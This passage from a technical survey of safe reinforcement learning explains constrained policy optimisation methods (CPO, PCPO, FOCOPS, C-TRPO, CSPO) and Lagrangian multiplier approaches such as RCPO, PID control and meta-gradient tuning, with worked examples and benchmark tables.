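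The cost limit can serve as a floor on return. If an episode has a fixed number of steps $T$ and no discounting, and the cost of each step is $r_{\max} - r$, then the expected cost is $Tr_{\max} - J$. For example, if $Tr_{\max} = 1{,}000$ and the target policy's expected return is 900, its expected cost is 100. A 10% cost allowance then limits the data-gathering policy's expected cost to 110, which keeps its expected return at 890 or more.

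However, this method estimates a policy's return, and a learning agent needs the gradient. *Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling* (Papini, Manganini et al., 2024) applies the idea of actively choosing where to sample to policy gradients. A safety limit would matter there too. When return is mostly noise, the best one-step policy for estimating the gradient picks each action with probability proportional to $\pi(a)\,|a-\mu|$, since actions close to the mean provide little information about the gradient. This reduces the variance by 36% but doubles the average squared distance from the mean. In a task with reward $-(a-a^*)^2$ and a mean near $a^*$, the agent would lose about twice as much reward by exploring.

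### Joining these methods to a return guarantee

Of these methods, only GPOMDP and control variates are part of an algorithm with a proven limit on the return lost when exploration noise changes. Papini and colleagues use both in that algorithm, SEPG. The papers on SVRPG, SRVR-PG, ProMP and MAME do not provide such a guarantee, and Chen and colleagues' limit applies to evaluating a fixed policy.

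A better meta-gradient estimator would be the easiest to add. Since SEPG does not need a bound on the meta-gradient's error, the agent could use a biased estimator such as low-variance curvature without weakening the guarantee. This might speed up learning, but it would not reduce the batch size needed for safety.

SVRPG could reduce that batch, but is harder to add. Its analysis bounds the average squared error of the gradient estimate by

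$$\frac{K\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|^2}{B} + \frac{V}{N},$$

where $V$ bounds the variance of a single-episode estimate and $K$ depends on the limits on the weights and on $\nabla\log\pi$. Chebyshev's inequality could turn this into an error limit for a safe step, except that no finite $K$ is available for a Gaussian policy. One inaccurate snapshot would also affect every update until the next.

Changing the noise adds another difficulty, because the importance weights may then compare policies with different noise. The agent would avoid this by changing the noise in phases, as Montenegro and colleagues did in 2025, and taking a new snapshot whenever $\sigma$ changed.

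## Constrained policy optimisation

Safe step sizes depend on a smoothness constant that is hard to compute for a neural network. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead limits how much the agent's behaviour may change in one update. It maximises return in a constrained Markov decision process and is designed to keep every policy used during training within or close to the cost limits.

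Ideally, each update would choose the best nearby policy that meets the limits. Since the agent has data only from the current policy, CPO uses a surrogate for the cost as well as for the return. Let $A$ and $A_c$ be the advantages of the current policy $\pi_k$ for reward and cost, and $\rho_k$ its discounted state frequencies. With a single cost and limit $d$, the update solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_k,\,a\sim\pi}[A(s,a)]$$

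$$\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_k,\,a\sim\pi}[A_c(s,a)] \le d, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_k}\big[D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)[s]\big] \le \delta.$$

The last condition defines the trust region, a set of policies similar enough to the current one for the surrogates to be useful. The KL divergence measures how far a new policy is from the current one, as the average of $\log(\pi(a|s)/\pi_k(a|s))$ over the new policy's actions. For a one-dimensional Gaussian policy, shifting the mean by $\Delta$ gives a divergence of $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. With the common setting $\delta = 0.01$, an update can shift the mean by about $0.14\sigma$ or change $\sigma$ by about 10%. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), published in 2015, already used this update without the cost constraint.

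### Solving for the update

A network with thousands of parameters makes this problem too expensive to solve exactly. CPO replaces the two surrogates with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. Let $\Delta$ now be the change in all the parameters, $g$ the gradient of the objective, $u$ the gradient of expected cost, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence. The constraint margin is $m = d - J_c(\pi_k)$. The problem becomes

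$$\max_\Delta\ g^\top\Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad u^\top\Delta \le m, \qquad \tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta \le \delta,$$

and its solution has the form

$$\Delta = \frac1\lambda H^{-1}(g - \nu u).$$

Here $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are Lagrange multipliers for the trust region and the cost limit. CPO computes both from scratch at every update. With one cost there is a closed formula. Put $q = g^\top H^{-1}g$, $r = g^\top H^{-1}u$ and $s = u^\top H^{-1}u$. If both constraints bind, then

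$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{q - r^2/s}{2\delta - m^2/s}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{r - \lambda m}{s}.$$

Suppose an agent has two parameters and maximises $x_1 + x_2$ inside the unit circle. Without a cost limit, the best step is $(0.71, 0.71)$, which gains 1.41. With the limit $x_1 \le 0.1$, the notation above gives $g = (1,1)$, $u = (1,0)$, $m = 0.1$, $2\delta = 1$ and $H$ equal to the identity matrix. The formulas then give $\lambda \approx 1.005$ and $\nu \approx 0.90$, so the step is $(0.1, 0.995)$ and gains 1.095. CPO keeps most of the original gain by turning the step along the limit. Shortening the original step until it met the limit would give $(0.1, 0.1)$, a gain of only 0.2.

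A full update goes as follows:

1. The agent collects episodes with $\pi_k$ and estimates $g$, $u$, $H$ and $m$.
2. If no step within the trust region could reach the cost limit, CPO drops the limit and takes a TRPO step.
3. If some steps would meet the limit and others would not, CPO solves the problem above.
4. If the policy is already so far over the limit that no step in the trust region would bring it back, CPO takes the recovery step $\Delta = -\sqrt{2\delta/s}\,H^{-1}u$, which reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores return.
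5. A line search shortens the proposed step until the sampled surrogates, without the linear and quadratic approximations, satisfy the constraints.

An infeasible policy does not always need the recovery step. If the limit in the example were $x_1 \le -0.5$, the solution would be $(-0.5, 0.87)$, which restores feasibility and still gains 0.37. If it were $x_1 \le -1.5$, no point in the circle would satisfy it. CPO would then step to $(-1, 0)$ and lose 1.

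### Exploring above a return floor

The same update can maximise exploration while keeping return above a floor. Let $A_E$ be the advantage for an exploration bonus, such as a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The bonus becomes the objective and the task return moves into the constraint:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_k,\,a\sim\pi}[A_E(s,a)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_k,\,a\sim\pi}[A(s,a)] \ge J_{\min},$$

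with the same trust region. An entropy bonus needs a small change, because it depends on the policy as well as on the states and actions. Its surrogate has to use the new policy's entropy. Achiam and colleagues did not test a return floor, but their theory covers it, since the cost can be minus the reward.

In the one-step task from the start of the report, expected return is $100 - 4\sigma^2$ and the floor is 90. Suppose the agent starts at $\sigma = 1$ and its objective is the policy's entropy. The margin is 6, so at first only the trust region limits the updates, and each one multiplies $\sigma$ by about 1.1. After four updates $\sigma$ is 1.49 and expected return is 91.1. The linear approximation of return now permits a 6% increase in $\sigma$, but because return curves downwards, that step would lower expected return to 89.93. The line search therefore shortens the step. The agent ends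 up near $\sigma = 1.58$, the largest value that the floor allows.

The line search can do this because the task has only one state, which makes the surrogate exact apart from sampling error. In longer tasks, the surrogate does not account for changes in which states the agent visits.

### How far the cost can exceed its limit

Achiam and colleagues bounded the resulting error in terms of $\varepsilon$, the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage.

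First, using the old policy's states instead of the new policy's in the performance difference lemma causes an error of at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\|\rho_{k+1}-\rho_k\|_1.$$

Second, the state frequencies can't differ much unless the policies do:

$$\|\rho_{k+1}-\rho_k\|_1 \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_k}\big[D_{TV}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k)[s]\big].$$

$D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, half the summed absolute difference between the action probabilities. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because one different action can alter every later state.

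Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, and averaging over states preserves the bound. The average total variation in the trust region is therefore at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$.

Finally, the surrogate cost of the new policy is at most $d$. Adding the error gives

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For a return floor, the same argument gives $J(\pi_{k+1}) \ge J_{\min} - \sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, with $\varepsilon$ computed from the reward advantages.

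With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted violation is about $1{,}400\varepsilon$. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the largest possible discounted cost is 100, so the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.07. At $\gamma = 0.995$, the value used in the CPO experiments, the permitted violation rises to about $5{,}600\varepsilon$.

The quantity $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the two policies become more alike. If the KL divergence were at most 0.01 in every state, $\varepsilon$ would be at most 0.14 times the largest cost advantage. The bound would still allow a violation of about 200 times this advantage. The trust region limits only the average divergence, so the policy can change much more in rarely visited states. The bound explains why smaller updates are safer, but it is far too loose to certify that a particular update is safe.

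This argument also gives an update that is guaranteed not to lower return or break the limit, provided that all quantities are exact and the starting policy is feasible. The update adds the error term to the surrogate cost, subtracts a similar term from the objective, and drops the fixed trust region. Achiam and colleagues chose not to use it because the steps would be too small when $\gamma$ is close to 1. For instance, if the margin were 1 and $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, a new policy with the same surrogate cost as the current one could have a KL divergence from it of at most $5\times10^{-7}$, about 20,000 times less than the usual trust region allows.

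### What separates the theorem from the code

Even the loose bound assumes that the agent solves the surrogate problem exactly. The implementation departs from it in several ways:

- **Sampling.** The agent estimates the gradients, the matrix $H$ and the margin from a finite batch. Unlike Safe Policy Gradient, CPO uses no confidence limits, so it has no stated probability of failure.
- **Learned advantages.** Neural networks estimate the reward and cost advantages. For the larger robots, Achiam and colleagues had to discount later cost estimates more heavily, because otherwise the algorithm greatly overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps.
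- **Local approximations.** The proposed step relies on linear surrogates and a quadratic divergence.
- **Matrix inversion.** Inverting $H$ is too expensive, so CPO approximates $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}u$ with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way to solve linear equations.
- **The line search.** It checks estimates from the old policy's data. It never measures the new policy's actual cost.
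- **Recovery.** The bound requires some policy in the trust region to meet the surrogate limit. When none does, it says nothing about the recovery step.

Achiam and colleagues tightened the constraint with cost shaping to allow for these errors. A learned model predicts the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state, and CPO adds this probability to the cost. The agent therefore incurs cost before it reaches an unsafe state.

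Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) write in *Embedding Safety into RL* that CPO tends to oscillate around the cost limit and overshoot it, partly because its cost estimates are noisy and partly because the limit has no effect on the update until the policy is close to it.

### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent is rewarded for running round a wide circle, but each step outside a strip narrower than the circle counts 1 towards the constraint. In Gather, it receives a reward of 10 for each apple it collects, and each bomb it picks up counts 1 towards the constraint. They trained a point mass, a four-legged robot called an ant, and a humanoid. All policies were Gaussian, with means from a small neural network and learned variances.

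| Task | Cost limit | Steps per episode | Steps per batch | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant, Circle | 10 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Humanoid, Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Point mass, Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant, Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |

CPO brought the cost close to its limit on all five tasks, and almost exactly to the limit with the point mass. It had plenty of data for this, with more than 3,000 episodes per batch on the point-mass Gather task, where the limit allowed roughly one bomb per ten episodes.

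The main comparison was with primal-dual optimisation, which keeps a Lagrange multiplier from one update to the next and raises it when the cost is too high. This method usually met the cost limit by the end of training, but not throughout. On the ant's Circle task, its cost rose sharply around update 350, when the ant learned to run and the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but greatly reduced its return. Fixed penalties were also hard to set. On the Circle task, the ant incurred enormous costs with a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn reward with a weight of 5.

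The results comparing CPO with primal-dual optimisation show the shaped cost, except on the point-mass Gather task. The shaped cost is never less than the true cost, so a policy at the shaped limit has some margin on the true cost. In a separate test without shaping, CPO still nearly met the true limit. Later evidence was less favourable. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) calls the comparison with primal-dual methods complicated, and the newer Safety Gym benchmark exposed CPO's limitations.

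### Projecting back to the limit

CPO's recovery step ignores return. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCPO, which splits every update into two steps. The first is a TRPO step to increase reward, ignoring cost. The second moves the policy to the nearest point that satisfies the linearised cost limit.

In the two-parameter example, PCPO's first step leads to $(0.71, 0.71)$ and the projection to $(0.1, 0.71)$. The gain is 0.81, less than CPO's 1.095, because PCPO doesn't use the room in the trust region that the projection frees up. PCPO has the advantage when the policy is far over the limit. With $x_1 \le -1.5$, it moves to $(-1.5, 0.71)$, which satisfies the linearised limit in one update and loses 0.79, compared with 1 for CPO's recovery step. But this point lies well outside the trust region, where the linear approximation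 is less reliable.

The theory has the same trade-off. When the current policy is feasible, PCPO's worst-case violation is the same as CPO's. When the current policy exceeds the limit by $v$, the bound replaces $\delta$ with $\delta + v^2/(2s)$, so the guarantee weakens as the violation grows. The proof assumes that the set of feasible policies is convex, which may not hold for neural networks.

"Nearest" can mean nearest in KL divergence or in ordinary distance between parameters. Yang and colleagues found that policies satisfied the constraints better with ordinary distance, while reward grew more steadily with KL divergence.

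They tested PCPO on Circle, Gather and two traffic-control tasks, with five runs each and a much smaller trust region, $\delta = 10^{-4}$. On average, PCPO had 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. For the same improvement in reward, it had 66 times less violation than CPO on the point-mass Circle task and 15 times less on Gather. Later comparisons do not show such a clear advantage. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, point out that PCPO did not consistently beat CPO even in the original PCPO experiments.

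### Doing without second derivatives

CPO and PCPO both need the matrix $H$, or at least products with its inverse. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that this kind of update is difficult to scale to harder tasks and larger models. FOCOPS, the method of Zhang, Vuong and Ross, avoids it by first asking which policy would be best if the agent could choose any action probabilities at all. The answer has a simple form:

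$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \pi_k(a|s)\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a) - \nu A_c(s,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Suppose the current policy is equally likely to take a risky action, whose reward and cost advantages are both 1, or a safe action, whose advantages are both −1. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\nu = 0$, the new policy takes the risky action 88% of the time. This falls to 73% at $\nu = 0.5$ and to 50% at $\nu = 1$.

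A neural network usually can't represent $\pi^*$ exactly, so FOCOPS trains it towards $\pi^*$ with ordinary gradient steps, skipping states where the policy has already changed too much. This approach avoids the errors from CPO's quadratic approximation and conjugate gradient method, though sampling error remains.

The worst-case bound on cost applies to the ideal policy $\pi^*$, but the agent runs the network's approximation of it. FOCOPS also doesn't solve for the multipliers exactly. It fixes $\lambda$ at a value found by search and adjusts $\nu$ gradually, raising it when the measured cost exceeds the limit. This gradual adjustment resembles the primal-dual method that CPO was meant to improve on.

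CUP, from *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), takes a reward step and then a projection, as PCPO does, but performs both with ordinary gradient steps, so it doesn't need convex approximations of the surrogates. It also extends the theoretical bounds to generalised advantage estimation, which most implementations use to estimate advantages.

In experiments by Milosevic and colleagues, FOCOPS and CUP earned high rewards but accumulated large constraint violations over training, so their simpler updates evidently did not prevent overshooting.

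### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Milosevic and colleagues presented C-TRPO at a conference in 2025. It reshapes the trust region to contain only policies that appear safe. It does this by adding a term to the KL divergence, which grows as the new policy uses up the constraint margin. For a policy that uses a fraction $x$ of the margin, one version of this term is $-\ln(1-x) - x$. With a weight of 1 on this term and $\delta = 0.01$, a single update can use at most about 13% of the remaining margin, however much return it would gain, whereas a CPO update could use all of it.

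If the policy exceeds the limit, C-TRPO reduces the cost to well below it (80% of the limit in the experiments) before optimising reward again, which keeps the agent from hovering at the boundary. The proof that policies stay safe covers an idealised version with exact quantities and infinitely small steps. In practice, the agent has to estimate its margin, and C-TRPO can still break the limit.

On eight simulated tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps each, C-TRPO earned competitive returns and met the cost limit at the end of training, while CPO and CUP did not. Its total violation during training was similar to PCPO's and lower than that of the other high-return methods.

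*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) starts instead from the primal-dual approach and aims to speed up recovery from violations. The shortest step back to a linearised limit has length $v/\|u\|$, where $v$ is the violation and $u$ is the cost gradient. For a violation of 5, the step has length 0.5 if the gradient has length 10, and 2.5 if the gradient has length 2. An ordinary multiplier pushes the policy further where the cost is steep, even though a shorter step is needed there. CSPO adds a correction based on the shortest step, but only when the policy exceeds the limit.

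Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine tasks, with five runs each and a cost limit of 25. The table gives results from the last 100 rounds of training on two of the tasks, making a humanoid run and steering a point robot to goals.

| Method | Humanoid: return | Humanoid: cost | Point robot: return | Point robot: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,213 | 18.3 | 22.6 | 26.9 |
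| PCPO | 4,706 | 14.7 | 19.8 | 27.1 |
| FOCOPS | 5,296 | 26.7 | 15.6 | 30.8 |
| C-TRPO | 5,451 | 15.9 | 19.3 | 24.8 |
| CSPO | 6,497 | 18.0 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

CPO, an older method, achieved a higher return than PCPO, FOCOPS and C-TRPO on both tasks, though it exceeded the cost limit with the point robot. C-TRPO met the limit on these two tasks but exceeded it on the other three navigation tasks. On a running task with the ant, CUP had a lower return than CPO (2,840 against 3,056) and a higher cost (26.6 against 19.6).

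CSPO kept its average cost below the limit on all nine tasks, but it did not always have the highest return. On a simulated cheetah task, its return was 2,008, while FOCOPS achieved 2,871 and also met the limit. Belouadah and colleagues set the strength of CSPO's correction separately for running and navigation tasks, which may have helped it. The results are averages from near the end of training, so they don't show whether every policy during training was safe.

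Other researchers keep CPO's update and change the quantity it limits. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a term to the constraint for rare, very high costs. A policy whose worst episodes have much higher costs than the rest must then keep its average cost further below the limit.

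## Lagrange multipliers that adjust during training

CPO computes new multipliers for every update. The simpler primal-dual approach keeps one multiplier throughout training and adjusts it after each batch of episodes. The policy update is then an ordinary gradient step on return minus weighted cost, with no matrix to invert and no line search. However, the multiplier can adjust too late.

### A saddle point and two updates

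For a policy with parameters $\theta$, one cost and a limit $d$, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) = J(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

For a fixed policy, minimising $\mathcal{L}$ over $\lambda$ gives $J$ if the policy stays within the limit and minus infinity if it doesn't. Choosing the policy that maximises this minimum is therefore the same as maximising return within the limit.

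Algorithms usually reverse the order and solve $\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda)$, because for a fixed $\lambda$ the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$. The two orders agree if $\mathcal{L}$ has a saddle point, a pair $(\theta^*,\lambda^*)$ where changing $\theta$ alone cannot raise $\mathcal{L}$ and changing $\lambda$ alone cannot lower it. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that the orders agree if some policy keeps its expected cost strictly below the limit and the agent can choose any stochastic policy. For a neural network with limited capacity, we have to assume separately that a saddle point exists.

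The agent looks for the saddle point with two alternating updates:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(J_c(\theta) - d)\}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(\nabla J(\theta) - \lambda\nabla J_c(\theta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. With a return floor, the bracket in the first update becomes $J_{\min} - J(\theta)$, so the multiplier rises whenever return is too low.

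### A multiplier that reacts late

In a simple example, a robot's policy has a single parameter, its speed $x$. Expected return is $10x - x^2/2$, expected cost (such as motor wear) is $x$, and the cost limit is 6. The best permitted speed is 6. The right multiplier is 4, because at that speed return rises at a rate of 4 per unit of cost. The table shows ten policies with $\eta = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ and exact gradients, with speed and multiplier both starting at zero. After measuring each policy's cost, the agent updates the multiplier and then the policy.

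| Policy | Cost | Multiplier after measuring the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 7.25 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 5 |
| 6 | 5.63 | 4.63 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 4.13 |
| 8 | 5.69 | 3.81 |
| 9 | 5.94 | 3.75 |

The multiplier stays at zero while the cost is below the limit, so nothing slows the robot down as it approaches the limit. Policy 2 crosses the limit, and the multiplier of 1.5 is too small to stop the speed from rising further. The multiplier keeps growing while the cost is over the limit, and by policy 5 it has reached 5, which is too high. The speed drops to 5.5, and the robot earns about 2 units less return than it safely could have. The ant in the CPO experiments overshot its limit for the same reason.

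### Putting the penalty into the reward

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) uses multipliers with actor-critic methods, in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict returns. A critic can learn from a few steps at a time if it predicts a discounted sum, but many useful constraints, such as a limit on a motor's average torque, don't have that form. The paper's algorithm, RCPO, therefore trains the policy and the critic on the reward $r - \lambda c$, where the per-step cost $c$ guides the policy toward satisfying the constraint, and updates $\lambda$ from the original constraint measured over whole episodes.

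RCPO provably converges to a feasible policy if every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies the constraint. The proof also requires the multiplier's step size to shrink relative to the policy's, so that the policy has nearly adapted to the current $\lambda$ before $\lambda$ moves again. This further delays the multiplier's response to violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that many policies may violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

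Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with fixed penalty weights on six simulated robots, using PPO and a limit of 25% on average torque. Each cell gives the final torque and return.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
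| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

The fixed weight worked well for the ant, but it reduced the cheetah's return to almost nothing and left the swimmer and the humanoid over the limit. RCPO didn't need this weight to be tuned, though it ended slightly over the limit on three robots. On the walker, an agent with no penalty stayed within the limit and earned almost six times as much as RCPO, so RCPO had apparently converged to a poor policy.

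RCPO remains in use. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) describes it as particularly suitable for greenhouses, where the aim is to keep long-term climate violations near a set level.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for measuring how well agents respect constraints while they train. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints, and they move around an arena to reach goals or press buttons. A new goal appears whenever they succeed, until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Touching a hazard adds to the cost but often does not slow the robot, so the quickest route can pass through hazards. The hazards are in new places in every episode, so the robot has to learn to avoid them using its sensors.

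*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for safe exploration and compared CPO with versions of TRPO and PPO that use a multiplier. According to Stooke and colleagues, the simple multiplier methods matched or outperformed CPO. This reversed the result of the original CPO experiments, perhaps because CPO's approximations are less accurate on harder tasks.

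The study also changed what researchers measure. Most benchmark comparisons report the return and cost of the final policy, but a method can cause a lot of damage during training and still end with a safe policy. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) credits Achiam and Amodei with adding the average cost over all of training, which accounts for that damage.

*GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark that builds on Safety Gym, is meant to let researchers compare existing algorithms under the same conditions and add new algorithms and tasks. Newer results have not settled how the algorithms rank. For example, CPO had a mixed record in the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues.

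### Treating the multiplier as a controller

Stooke and colleagues noticed that the usual multiplier update is a standard device from control engineering, the integral controller. It adds up past errors, so its output peaks only when the error has already returned to zero. In the table the multiplier peaks at policy 5, just as the cost is about to drop back below the limit. They added the two other terms of a PID controller, which engineers use in all sorts of machines:

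$$\lambda_k = \max\{0,\ K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D\, D_k\}.$$

Here $\Delta_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess cost, $I_k$ is its running total (never below zero), and $D_k$ is the rise in cost since the previous policy, or zero if the cost fell. Setting $K_P = K_D = 0$ recovers the usual method.

The proportional term $K_P$ damps the oscillation. For very small steps and an equality constraint, the policy parameters move like a weight on a spring:

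$$\ddot\theta + \big(A + K_P\,\nabla\Delta\,\nabla\Delta^\top\big)\,\dot\theta + K_I\,\Delta\,\nabla\Delta = 0,$$

where $A$ is the friction that comes from the curvature of the return and the cost. In the robot example $A$ is 1, so $K_P = 1$ doubles the friction. With $K_I = 1$ as before, the costs from policy 2 onwards become 7.5, 7.25, 6.63, 6.31, 6.16, 6.08, 6.04 and 6.02. The multiplier reaches its correct value of 4 at policy 3 and stays there.

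By the usual measures, the damped run looks slightly worse than the original, with a final cost of 6.02 instead of 5.94 and an average cost of 5.70 instead of 5.68. Stooke and colleagues instead summed the amounts by which policies exceeded the limit, without subtracting anything for policies that stayed below it. That sum is 4.0 for the damped run and 5.0 for the original.

Proportional control does not affect the first crossing, since both runs reach 7.5 at policy 2. The derivative term can act earlier because it responds to a rising cost even below the limit. In the example, $K_D = 1$ raises the multiplier to 4 while the cost is still 5, and the next policy reaches only 5.5. But the multiplier then falls to zero because the cost is no longer rising quickly, and the policy after that jumps to 7.75. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term can cause instability, and smooth the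 proportional and derivative signals.

They tested the controllers with PPO on Safety Gym. The usual method oscillated or overshot on most tasks. On a hard task for the four-legged robot, with a cost limit of 50 and four runs per setting, adding proportional control reduced most oscillations to the level of random noise for any $K_I$ above $10^{-4}$. Without a proportional term, a large $K_I$ also removed the oscillations, but it lowered return because the multiplier swung between extremes. On another task, derivative control removed the overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

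The right multiplier still depends on the units of the reward. If all rewards are ten times larger, $\lambda^*$ is too, and the controller's settings have to change to match. Stooke and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. Learning curves were then nearly identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. Even with these methods, any particular policy may still exceed the limit.

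### Tuning the multiplier's step size with a meta-gradient

The step size $\beta$ can also be learned. Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, did this with a method called MetaL. It builds on D4PG, an actor-critic algorithm that learns from stored experience. MetaL writes the step size as $\beta e^m$ and tunes $m$ as follows:

1. The agent updates the multiplier with the current step size.
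2. It updates the critic and the policy on one part of a batch, using the new multiplier.
3. It measures the critic's prediction error on the rest of the batch.
4. It changes $m$ in the direction that would have reduced this error.

The prediction error measures neither return nor constraint violation. When Calian and colleagues used the policy's loss instead, they got their worst results. They attribute this to D4PG depending on an accurate critic to find good actions.

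The experiments tested the method on four simulated control tasks, with eight runs per setting, and deliberately included limits that no agent could meet while doing the task. The score is the return, which is at most 1,000, minus 1,000 times the excess cost.

| Method | Return | Excess cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG, no constraint | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |
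| D4PG with RCPO's multiplier | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |

MetaL had the best score but exceeded the limits by more than the RCPO version did. If the score subtracted more than about 3,700 times the excess cost, the RCPO version would rank above MetaL.

The difference comes mostly from the limits that were impossible to meet. The usual multiplier keeps growing for as long as the cost is too high, so the agent eventually stops pursuing the task. In MetaL, $m$ falls, the step size shrinks almost to zero and the multiplier stops changing, which preserves a reasonable return. When a limit was achievable, MetaL did about as well as the RCPO version. Calian and colleagues intended the method for soft constraints, where a violation is undesirable but not catastrophic, so it is a poor fit for a floor that the agent must respect.

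### Letting the agent tune its own safety threshold

*Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024) applies meta-gradients to the safety limit itself. It adds a Lagrange multiplier to SAC, along with a second critic that predicts the discounted probability of a future failure. One meta-gradient tunes the limit on this probability, and another tunes the weight of SAC's entropy bonus. The second moves the weight towards the value that gives the updated policy the best balance of return and safety from the starting states, so the agent can explore less when random actions are dangerous.

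The rule for the threshold is odder, because it moves the threshold towards values that make the updated policy score worse on its combined objective. Honari and colleagues justify this as a way to capture the policy's worst-case performance. The threshold starts at 1, which permits any probability of failure.

They compared this with the same algorithm using a hand-tuned threshold. Each cell gives the return and the share of training episodes with a violation.

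| Task | Hand-tuned threshold | Meta SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running | 956, 0.42 | 813, 0.49 |
| Arm closing a drawer | 2.2, 0.69 | 63.1, 0.20 |
| Car driving in a circle | 11.7, 0.10 | 13.8, 0.31 |
| Arm pushing a box | −6.6, 0.66 | 7.5, 0.004 |
| Hand turning an egg | 128.7, 0.21 | 115.4, 0.11 |

Violations were much rarer on three tasks but more frequent on the humanoid and car tasks, which come from Safety Gymnasium, another successor to Safety Gym. Meta SAC-Lag also started from multipliers that the researchers had tuned for the comparison method, so it still needed some manual work.

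Honari and colleagues then trained a real robot arm to pour coffee into a cup, counting collisions and spills as violations. The arm learned the task without extra rewards for smooth movement, and its results were comparable to those of policies trained in simulation. The method saves work when nobody knows what threshold to choose, but it is unsuitable when the designer has already decided how much loss is acceptable, because the agent changes that limit.

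### A safe average and a safe final policy

Many convergence proofs for multiplier methods concern the average of all the policies in a run. The reason is easy to see from the update. Each step leaves the multiplier at or above $\lambda + \beta(J_c - d)$, so adding up $K$ steps from $\lambda = 0$ gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big) \le \frac{\lambda_K}{\beta K},$$

where $\lambda_K$ is the multiplier after the last step. As long as the multiplier stays bounded, the average violation shrinks to zero or below. In the first robot run the bound is 0.375, and the average cost of 5.68 is comfortably under the limit of 6. Four of the ten policies still broke it. Their violations cancel against the policies that stayed below, including the robot at rest.

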